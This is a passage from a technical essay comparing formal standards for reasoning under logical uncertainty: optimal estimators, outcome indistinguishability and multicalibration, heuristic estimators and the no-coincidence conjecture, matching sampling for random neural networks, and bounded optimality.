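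If P's errors have a large correlation c with some test S, then P + cS is a better estimator. Adding cS changes the average squared error by −2c² plus c² times the average of S², which lowers it by at least c². If an estimator's error is within 0.0001 of the best, its errors therefore can't have a correlation much above 0.01 with any test. Conversely, if P's errors are uncorrelated with every fast test, they are uncorrelated with P − Q for any rival estimator Q, which implies that Q can't be noticeably more accurate. The two conditions are nearly equivalent, differing by a square root in one direction. This difference doesn't matter for the definition above, because the square root of a negligible function is also negligible.

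Calibration follows from the same argument. Suppose the relevant ε(k) is 10^(−6) and P assigns probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8 to 1% of the questions. Then the answer is yes for between 69% and 81% of those questions. If P assigns such probabilities to only one question in 10,000, the guaranteed range widens to between 60% and 90%.

### Uniqueness and existence

Two estimators that pass every test must nearly agree on average. If P₁ and P₂ both pass, the errors of each are uncorrelated with the test P₁ − P₂. The difference between these two correlations is the average of (P₁ − P₂)², so that average must be negligible. This rules out the freedom that Pettigrew's standard leaves, although two optimal estimators can still disagree about rare questions.

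But an optimal estimator may not exist. Suppose there is only one question of each size, such as whether digit number a(k) of pi is a 7, where a is the Ackermann function. At every size, either a program that always outputs 0 or one that always outputs 1 is exactly right, so P's error must be negligible too. If no fast program can work out the digits, there is no optimal estimator. A logical inductor still gives each claim a probability of about 10% if the digits are hard enough to predict.

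Kosoy proves two general existence theorems for a weaker kind of optimality. In the first, programs receive "advice", an extra string for each problem size and time budget, which they don't have to compute. With advice of logarithmic length, every problem has an optimal estimator, because the advice can be the best program of that length, though there may be no way to find that program.

The second theorem covers problems for which a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, or unbiased estimates of the answers. The one-way function problem qualifies, since anyone can pick x and y first and then compute h(x). The estimator tries every program of up to l bits on l⁴ generated examples and uses the one with the smallest squared error. For l = 20, it tries about 2 million programs on 160,000 examples each, or 3.4 × 10^11 runs. The running time stays polynomial because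 l grows only logarithmically.

In these theorems, the estimator's excess error has to be small on a weighted average over time budgets, but not at every budget. This is achievable because squaring the budget can lower the best error substantially only a limited number of times. A constant forecast of 1/2 has a squared error of 0.25, and the best error can only fall as the budget grows. So if the budget is repeatedly squared, from 10 to 10², 10⁴, 10⁸ and so on, at most 25 steps can lower the best error by 0.01 or more.

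The basic standard is still asymptotic, but in the problem size k instead of days. A fast program can store the answers to finitely many questions, which is why Kosoy doesn't require the smallest possible error at every size. An optimal estimator could therefore output nonsense for every k up to 10^100. The definition also gives no formula for ε(k), which can differ for each rival Q.

### At most 25 corrections

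*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) fixes both the permitted error e and the class of tests in advance. It imagines a medical board auditing a program that forecasts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or simulated ones, drawn at random from the program's forecasts so that a patient with a 70% forecast survives in 70% of the draws. A test takes a file with its outcome and outputs yes or no. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in the class, the probability of a yes differs by at most e between real and simulated outcomes.

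This difference is again a correlation with the forecaster's errors. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the corresponding S is the test's answer for outcome 1 minus its answer for outcome 0. Real outcomes may be fully determined in advance, so arithmetical questions can replace the patients.

Forecasts that pass always exist, and a simple procedure leads to them:

1. Start with a forecast of 1/2 for every question. If the answers are 0 or 1, the mean squared error is 0.25.
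2. Look for a test whose correlation c is above e or below −e. If there is none, stop.
3. Add cS to the forecasts, replace any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1, and return to step 2.

By the earlier calculation, each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least c², which is more than e². Limiting the forecasts to between 0 and 1 never moves them further from the answers. Since the error can't fall below zero, there are at most 0.25/e² corrections, which is 25 for e = 0.1 and 2,500 for e = 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on the number of questions or tests, or on how hard the answers are to compute. Dwork and colleagues add only half of cS each time, which guarantees that the error falls by at least 3e²/4 and allows up to 33 corrections for e = 0.1.

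One example is the question of whether a random whole number up to a million is prime. This range contains 78,498 primes, and all but one are odd. Suppose e is 0.01 and the class has three tests, which pick out all numbers, even numbers and odd numbers respectively.

| Correction | Failing test | Correlation | Forecast for even numbers | Forecast for odd numbers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
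| Start | | | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | All numbers | −0.422 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.0723 |
| 2 | Even numbers | −0.039 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.0700 |
| 3 | Odd numbers | +0.039 | 0.039 | 0.118 | 0.0677 |
| 4 | Even numbers | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0.118 | 0.0671 |
| 5 | Odd numbers | +0.020 | 0.020 | 0.137 | 0.0666 |

After five corrections, all three correlations are within 0.01 of zero and the procedure stops. With e = 0.1, it would have stopped after the first correction, leaving a forecast of 7.8% for every even number. A test that picks out a share w of the questions can only detect an average error above e/w on those questions. Even numbers make up half the questions, so with e = 0.1 the test can only detect an average error above 0.2 on them.

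The final forecaster can also be fairly small. Dwork and colleagues measure size by the number of gates in a logic circuit. If every test has at most s gates, each correction adds at most about 3s gates. With tests of 1,000 gates and e = 0.1, a forecaster of about 100,000 gates is enough, however hard the true answers are to compute.

### Finding the test that fails

The bound limits the number of corrections but not the computation needed to find them. Dwork and colleagues suggest that an auditor could try every test in the class, but with 2^100 tests this is infeasible. The number of examples is a smaller problem, because about 60,000 labelled examples are enough to estimate the correlations of all 2^100 tests to within 0.05, with a 1% chance of failure.

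Suppose the answers come from a pseudorandom function with a 100-bit secret key. A forecast of 1/2 fails the test with the right key built in, with a correlation of 1/2, and one correction then makes every forecast exactly right. But finding this test means finding the key, which is infeasible under the usual cryptographic assumptions. So the theorem guarantees that a small, good forecaster exists, but not that anyone can build it.

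### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration, a closely related standard from research on fairness, requires forecasts to be calibrated both overall and within every group in a chosen collection. For example, a forecaster who gives every odd number up to a million a 15.7% chance of being prime is calibrated on these numbers overall. But 5 is the only prime among the 100,000 that end in 5, while 19.6% of the others are prime. So she fails multicalibration if the collection includes the numbers that end in 5.

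According to *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), multicalibrated forecasts exist for any collection of large groups, and computing them need be only slightly harder than deciding who belongs to each group. Group size matters because the limit on corrections rises as groups get smaller. Suppose the average forecast in a group must be within 0.1 of the truth. If the group contains only 1% of the questions, e must be 0.001 instead of 0.1, which raises the limit from 25 to 250,000.

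Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration is essentially outcome indistinguishability for tests that are given the forecast for the question being tested. If the tests aren't given any forecasts, the corresponding standard is multi-accuracy, which only requires the average forecast in each group to be about right.

The forecaster can grow much faster if tests can also use its forecasts on other questions, because each corrected version must then contain copies of its predecessor to supply those forecasts. If each test can look up 10 forecasts, the corrected version can contain 21 copies, so 33 corrections could multiply the forecaster's size by about 4 × 10^43. Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues prove that if counting the groups of k mutual acquaintances in a network is as hard as it seems, no fixed polynomial in the tests' running time and 1/e can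 bound the forecaster's running time. Their tests use the forecasts on easier questions to check those on harder ones, so a fast test can check answers that would take far too long to compute directly.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2009, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved an existence theorem. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) identifies it with the existence theorem for multi-accuracy, and *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) strengthens it and extends it to answers of several bits. In the 2009 theorem, the forecaster can be up to about 1/e² times larger than the tests it has to pass. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan also gave counterexamples that seemed to show that a forecaster can't pass tests much larger than itself.

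Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, avoid those counterexamples by letting the size of the tests depend on the function the forecaster must predict. Suppose a forecaster has s gates and the tests have up to s^100 gates. If one of these tests finds a correlation above e, adding the correction gives a larger forecaster whose mean squared error is lower by at least e². The argument then repeats from the new size. With e = 0.1 this can happen at most 25 times, so at some size a forecaster must pass tests far larger than itself.

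This guarantee has explicit but enormous numbers. For questions of n bits, Dwork and Tankala show only that a suitable size, which depends on the function, lies between n and n^(10^300).

They also find that a weaker condition, multi-accuracy combined with overall calibration, can replace multicalibration in some applications. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), which incorporates their results, confirms that adding approximate calibration to multi-accuracy adds little to the forecaster's size. The size then grows like 1/e², whereas the known methods for one common definition of multicalibration need 1/e⁴. With e = 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and 100 million.

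Two papers study how many labelled examples a learner needs for multicalibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound by constructing groups for which any multicalibrated forecaster would reveal a hidden codeword, and shows that recovering the codeword takes many examples. For the upper bound, it runs an online forecaster through the examples and averages the results. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends this approach to other forecasting targets. Its polynomial-time version relies on an optimisation oracle, a subroutine assumed to be available, so the computationally demanding search may only have moved into the oracle.

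### Compared with logical induction

These standards give numerical error bounds because they assume more than logical induction does. They need a distribution over questions, and finding the corrections requires labelled examples. Logical induction's trader criterion needs only a deductive process, but it gives no error bound for any particular day.

Kosoy explains why some questions don't fit the first approach. We can predict how long it would take to settle a bet on whether 7,614,829 is prime, but nobody knows how long it would take to settle whether an odd perfect number exists. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. A logical inductor gives probabilities to both of these claims, but it is hard to see what the labelled examples for them would be.

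Even when a question does fit, the right forecast depends on the distribution it was drawn from. About 6.5% of seven-digit numbers are prime, but the chance is zero if the person choosing the number always multiplies two primes. Someone facing a single question has to decide which distribution it came from. Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator remains optimal if a fast program reweights the questions, but concentrating the weight on a share w of them can multiply the excess error by 1/w.

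### Wrong about the question that matters

A forecaster can pass every test in the class and still be badly wrong about one important question. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that outcome indistinguishability doesn't require forecasts to be close to the true probabilities, so an incorrect model can pass every efficient test.

How serious the error is depends on why the tests miss it. When the answers are pseudorandom, a forecast of 1/2 is always off by 1/2, but no fast program could do noticeably better. Blaming a limited reasoner for this error would again require it to be logically omniscient.

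The objection is much stronger when the error is easy to see but rare. With e = 0.1, a forecaster can give 0% to every member of a group that contains 5% of the questions, even if the right answer for all of them is yes. A fast test may recognise the group, but its correlation is only 0.05, so the forecaster passes. Lowering e helps, but the maximum number of corrections grows quickly. Detecting an average error of 0.1 in a group that contains one question in a million requires e = 10^(−7), which allows up to 2.5 × 10^13 corrections.

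If the forecaster knows in advance which group matters, she can change the distribution so that the group makes up half of it. Then e = 0.05 is enough, and she needs at most 100 corrections. She still needs labelled examples from that group, and the guarantee covers only the group's average. These standards provide no similar remedy for a question unlike any she has seen answered.

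## Estimates judged by the arguments they take into account

A mathematician can often use an argument to estimate a quantity without having seen any similar question answered. For example, nobody knows whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but a short calculation suggests how common such pairs should be. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose judging such estimates by whether they follow from the arguments considered so far and change in the right way when someone adds another.

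### Independent until an argument shows otherwise

By the prime number theorem, about 1 in every ln N whole numbers near N is prime. For N = 10^100, ln N is about 230, so a number of that size has a heuristic probability of 0.43% of being prime. Learning that the number is odd doubles this to 0.87%.

It is much harder to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, because this depends on how the two events are related. The presumption of independence is the rule of multiplying the separate probabilities until there is an argument that the events are connected. Here it gives 0.43% × 0.43%, or about 1 in 53,000. But if x is a large prime, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A large prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 is not divisible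 by 3 only half the time, instead of two-thirds of the time, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4.

| Argument added | Multiplies the estimate by | Estimate that x and x + 2 are both prime |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 in 53,019 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 1 in 26,509 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 1 in 35,346 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 1 in 37,702 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 1 in 38,780 |
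| Divisibility by all larger primes | 0.966 | 1 in 40,156 |

The last estimate agrees with a famous conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood and with counts of actual primes, but nobody has proved it.

For x and x + 1, the presumption of independence is badly misleading. The initial estimate is again 1 in 53,000, and the presumption predicts with probability 1 that both numbers are prime in infinitely many such pairs. But one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair of primes. Taking divisibility by 2 into account corrects the estimate by multiplying it by 0. Christiano, Neyman and Xu acknowledge that their probabilities cover only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that somebody will find a new argument. Anyone betting on such an estimate therefore has to allow separately for undiscovered arguments.

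They also apply the method to Fermat's equation, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The equation has no solutions for fourth powers, but the presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance that one exists. Finding no solution where a, the larger number on the left, is 6 lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Two more arguments, about how fourth powers are spaced and what remainders they leave when divided by 5, raise it to 1.7% and then 2.2%. Checking a modest number of small cases lowers it to about 0.01%.

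For cubes, the method at first gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. It predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million, which would leave only about a 5% chance of finding none, but a search finds none. The reason is an identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the probability drops from 1 to 0.

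Such reversals seem to be rare. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. A solution was found in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### What an estimator has to satisfy

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a finite set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess. It resembles a proof checker, except that a proof checker gives no answer until it receives a complete proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any arguments, each digit should count as 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof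 that the digit for √102 is 4 lowers it back to 90. With all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, which is exact.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** Once the arguments include a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is never negative.
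- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument that has nothing to do with X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- **Order and repetition.** Rearranging or repeating the arguments makes no difference.
- **Independence.** If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or connects two quantities.

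These properties apply after any finite set of arguments, not just in the limit. Like Pettigrew's standard, they require coherence relative to what the reasoner has worked out, but they leave less freedom. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5 can coherently give "A and B" anything from 0.1 to 0.5, but the presumption of independence requires 0.3.

In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six properties. Simple candidates fail. For instance, an estimator that outputs the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds isn't linear. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the four products always add up to 1.

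Assuming that everything is independent doesn't work either. Christiano, Neyman and Xu give the example of a small logic circuit with three random input bits. Its output is 1 if exactly one of two intermediate bits is 1, and each of those is 1 with probability 3/8. If they were independent, the output would be 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. But they depend on a shared input, and both are 1 with probability 1/4. Once an argument establishes this, the estimate becomes 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4, or 25%, the correct value. They also tried an estimator that tracks any correlations named in the arguments, but it often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

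They deliberately don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2.

Valid arguments can make an estimate worse by chance when someone looks for them without bias, but a dishonest person can cause this on purpose. For example, if ten of twenty unknown digits average 7 and the other ten average 2, their sum is 90. An estimator that assumes an average of 4.5 for unknown digits also starts at 90. If someone then supplies proofs for only the ten higher digits, the estimate rises to 70 + 45 = 115. Every argument is valid and the estimator has made no mistake, but the estimate is now less accurate. So even an estimator with all six properties would give no bound on its error.

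A heuristic estimator should respond to an argument itself, but a logical inductor has to meet a different standard. Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out that a logical inductor would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because somebody showed it the argument about divisibility. It would come to trust arguments of this kind only after they had led to good predictions for some time.

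### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

The six properties may not be enough to single out a good estimator, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues look for another property. They propose that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, because it could correct any error it could predict. They compare two ways of making this precise.

The subjective approach uses the estimator's own expectations. Write G(Y | S) for the estimate of Y given the set of arguments S. If S contains all the arguments in a smaller set R, then the estimator should satisfy

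- G(G(Y | S) | R) = G(Y | R).

In the example with square roots, the estimate after the proof about √101 is 90.5. At that point, the estimator should also predict 90.5 for its estimate after the proof about √102. The later estimate is 90, but the first proof gives no reason to expect a decrease. A stronger condition requires the estimator to predict no correlation between its error about one quantity and its estimate of any other.

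An estimator could satisfy the equation by recognising questions about its own future estimates and repeating its present estimate, without handling any other question better. The equation is also little help in designing an estimator, because even its simplest consequences involve the estimator's own program, which nobody has written yet.

The objective approach avoids this by averaging over a known distribution of problems. Like multi-accuracy, it limits how much the estimator's errors can correlate with a set of easily computed quantities, called predictors, but it requires the correlation to be exactly zero. Suppose Y is 2c + 3d, where c and d are independent random numbers that average 0. The estimate 3d is right on average, but its error is 2c, which anyone who knows c can predict.

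Christiano, Hilton and colleagues found obstacles in both problems they studied. One problem is to estimate the average product of several normally distributed quantities that may be correlated. They prove that finding an accurate estimator that is a linear combination of the predictors is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They conjecture that finding any accurate estimator is also infeasible. An estimator can be approximately accurate under some assumptions about the predictors.

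The other problem is to estimate the permanent of a square matrix, which is defined like the determinant but with only plus signs. For example, the permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. Linear regression on three predictors gives an accurate estimator, but it sometimes outputs a negative number for a matrix of positive entries, whose permanent must be positive.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. Let x be a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose we estimate x² as a constant plus a multiple of x. The accurate estimate is x − 1/6, because its error averages 0 and is uncorrelated with x. This is the best such estimate on average, but at x = 0.1 it gives about −0.07, and a square can't be negative. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues conclude that the objective approach is unlikely to succeed. They leave open how else to state that errors should be unpredictable.

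### Coincidences and their reasons

A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if it leaves out an important argument, so it matters whether such an argument always exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For instance, if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, there should be some explanation, even if not a proof.

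The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Neyman and Xu developed heuristic estimators, also produced *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits. These circuits map each string of 3n bits to a string of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros has an output that ends in n zeros.

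Suppose n is 10. Then 2^20 inputs, or about a million, end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of all strings, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of getting none would be about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445). Yet the circuit that flips every bit has property P, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

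The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that some polynomial-time program, the verifier, can recognise all such reasons:

- For every circuit with property P, there is a piece of advice, of length polynomial in the circuit's size, that makes the verifier accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the verifier accept.

The 1% matters because a verifier that never accepted a circuit without property P would be an ordinary proof checker for the property, and its existence would imply that NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that equality, which means roughly that whenever a formula has no solution, there is a short proof of this. The conjecture is weaker because the advice only has to make the property plausible. For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n inputs are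 relevant, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of violating property P, so the probability that the property holds is about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier should accept this circuit even if the property turns out to be false.

An earlier version of the conjecture used the property that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. The center dropped it partly because a verifier could test a few random inputs instead of using advice. In the current version, testing inputs doesn't help because an output that ends in n zeros can be too rare to find.

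Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The center suspects that the usual axioms of set theory can't settle it even if it is true, since no proof could exclude a circuit that has property P by pure luck. The calculation above also assumes, without proof, that random reversible circuits behave like random rearrangements. Hilton says that if property P turned out not to be a surprising coincidence for random circuits, the center would have to abandon the conjecture. The Alignment Forum post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, with one extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

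Some unlikely events need no explanation because there are so many chances for one to happen. In Hilton's example, a possibility takes 10 bits to specify and should occur 1% of the time. There are 1,024 possibilities of that length, so it is unsurprising if about 10 of them occur. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than such a count predicts.

### Matching random sampling

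If a quantity is the average of a function over random inputs, we can estimate it without taking any arguments into account by running the function on many random inputs and averaging the results. For a yes-or-no quantity with probability p, the standard error after N samples is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is at most 0.005 for 10,000 samples. This finite-time guarantee requires no knowledge of how the function works, so it is a natural minimum standard for any more sophisticated method.

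But sampling is impractical for rare events. An event of probability one in a billion appears on average once in a billion samples, and there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear in that many samples at all. Estimating its probability to within about 10% takes 100 billion samples.

Arguments can estimate small probabilities with far fewer runs than direct sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an event that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The event has probability 10^(−18), so sampling it directly would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about 3 million runs. But this estimate depends heavily on the argument that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10^(−6),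 a trillion times higher.

The center's matching sampling principle says that a method based on arguments can always do at least as well as sampling. More exactly, for every family of functions there is an estimator, and for every function in the family there is an explanation not much longer than the function's own description, such that for every e > 0:

- The estimator takes at most a constant times as long as running the function on 1/e² inputs.
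- Its squared error is at most e² times the variance of the function's output, which is what 1/e² samples would achieve.
- The estimator is mechanistic.

The requirement as stated would let the explanation simply contain the answer. The center therefore gives the function a second input, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over this input.

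"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never extrapolates from the cases it has examined to those it hasn't. Suppose an argument supports an estimate of 0 for the average of a function of n bits, and evaluating the function on 100 inputs then gives 1 each time. A sampling method would now estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2^n, because it would include the 100 known outputs but keep the estimate of 0 for the other inputs.

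That estimate is far off if the function always outputs 1, and the principle requires an explanation that corrects it. But a cautious estimate can also be more accurate than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of a function that is 1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. Suppose we want its average up to 2^30, about a billion, and its values at 1,000 random numbers add up to 20. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate is 20/2^30, or practically 0. If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of 0, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times more accurate. That independence is unproved, but the Riemann hypothesis would imply that the average is close enough to 0 for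 this estimate.

The principle requires a mechanistic estimator only to match sampling, because some functions have no structure left to explain. Suppose a circuit's output depends on only 10 of its input bits, with no pattern across their 1,024 possible settings. With enough time for 512 runs, a mechanistic estimator can check half of the settings and count the rest as 50/50. Its typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for sampling, and no argument could reduce it much further.

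The matching sampling principle is a conjecture, and Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* also calls it one. The conjecture is only that an explanation exists. Finding one may be infeasible, as with finding the secret key of a pseudorandom function. In a second version of the principle, the explainer can therefore observe how the function was built, and has about as much time as it took to build.

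### Random networks as a test case

The center has tested the principle on particular families of functions. In 2025 it reported mechanistic methods that compete with sampling for three kinds of random problem, though it had not yet published the details:

- the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of each of k other random directions
- the probability that random truth values satisfy a random logical formula
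- the permanent of a table whose entries are 1 or −1 at random

For the problem about directions, the method adds one condition at a time and replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial, whose average it can compute exactly.

The most developed results are about neural networks with random weights. Such a network takes a list of n numbers, where n is its width, multiplies it by a table of weights, applies a fixed function to each result, and repeats this for several layers. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a given network over normally distributed inputs. Their method starts with the means, variances and covariances of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any input through the network. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order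 cumulants, which measure how far a distribution is from normal.

Tracking means and covariances can take fewer steps than sampling, depending on the accuracy required. In a network of width 100, with all constants set to 1, running one input takes about 100², or 10,000, steps. Tracking means and covariances takes about 100³, or a million, steps and gives a squared error of 1/10,000. Sampling needs 10,000 inputs, or 100 million steps, to reach the same error. For a squared error only slightly below 1/100, tracking means alone is not accurate enough, so covariances are still needed and the method still takes about a million steps. Sampling then needs only about 100 inputs, which also takes about a million steps.

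Wu and colleagues prove two theorems for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The basic method matches sampling up to a constant factor. A version that stores the higher-order cumulants more compactly is faster than sampling by a factor of n, the network's width, when the required squared error is at most about 1/n². Both theorems concern the average over random weights as the width grows, and their constants may depend on the number of layers. They therefore give a rate but no specific width at which the method becomes faster than sampling.

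The experiments use networks of width 256 that replace negative numbers with 0, which the theorems don't cover. Wu and colleagues took about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers and equal computation, the squared error of their best versions was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but minor operations take up most of the running time in the current programs.

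The method's advantage was clearest for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation typically has a relative error of about 1,000% at that probability, so guessing 0 would be more accurate. The method outperformed all competing methods down to probabilities of around 2 in 100 million.

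Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose similar networks as a test for the conjecture, which requires random objects that behave as if they had no structure. They prove that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function applied at each layer is nonlinear and averages 0 on a standard normal input. A function that replaces negative numbers with 0 doesn't qualify, because its average is about 0.4, but subtracting that average from its output makes it qualify.

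Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for random networks with very many layers, or for narrow ones when the required error goes to zero. The Alignment Research Center has started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

Optimised functions are a harder test because their weights are no longer independent. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method based on samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives only its author's own views, says that the center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use an explanation of a function's structure. He writes that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

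## The best program for a given machine

A limited reasoner has to decide what to think about and when to stop, as well as which probabilities to assign. Logical inductors do not choose what to think about, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory behind them gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task needs. Another kind of standard scores the reasoner's whole program by its results, including any losses from thinking too long.

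### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use chess to explain why they judge programs instead of individual choices. A program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time. Requiring the program to carry out the most useful calculations that fit in the time for each move may not help, because identifying those calculations can be harder than choosing the move.

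The definition of bounded optimality starts from a machine M, a class E of environments with a probability for each, and a utility function that scores what happens. The value V(l, M, E) of a program l is its expected score when M runs it in those environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value.

If a machine has finite memory, a best program for it must exist. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and at least one of them must have the highest expected score against a given set of chess opponents. So this standard is always achievable, unlike coherence, but nobody knows which program meets it.

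In simple cases we can find the best program. Suppose rule A takes 2 seconds and gives a recommendation worth 0.2 on average, rule B takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and rule C takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. At the deadline, the program acts on the best recommendation it has, and scores nothing if it has none.

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
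|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A, then C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

If the deadline is known, the best program is the most valuable single rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain, running a sequence of rules can be better than running any single one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that sorts letters by reading postcodes with neural networks. Slower networks are more accurate, but the next letter may arrive at any time. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware.

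They also prove a finite bound for a designer who must learn the rules from examples. Suppose each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within 0.01 of the truth. The resulting program's value is then within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the best program's value. If the best program has five rules, and each of the two conditions fails with probability 0.1% for each rule, the bound holds with probability at least 99%.

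### Matching every rival on a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian suspected that strict bounded optimality was too strict to allow many general results. A slightly different machine may have a different best program, and a program is not optimal if another scores even slightly higher. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors. They count it as progress when a sorting algorithm needs about n log n steps instead of n², but not when someone replaces a multiplication with a faster instruction. Their results therefore apply across different machines, and they can analyse algorithms built from other algorithms.

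The asymptotic version of bounded optimality allows the same slack. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l obtains on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are numbers k and N such that, for every rival l′ and every n greater than N,

- V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n),

where kM is a version of M that runs k times as fast. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs decide for themselves when to stop thinking.

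This standard lets a program produce nonsense on every problem of complexity N or less, and it puts no limit on N or k. An average-case version compares expected values over the whole class of environments, which removes N but still allows any k. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that met either version "unless k were enormous".

### A quarter of the elapsed time

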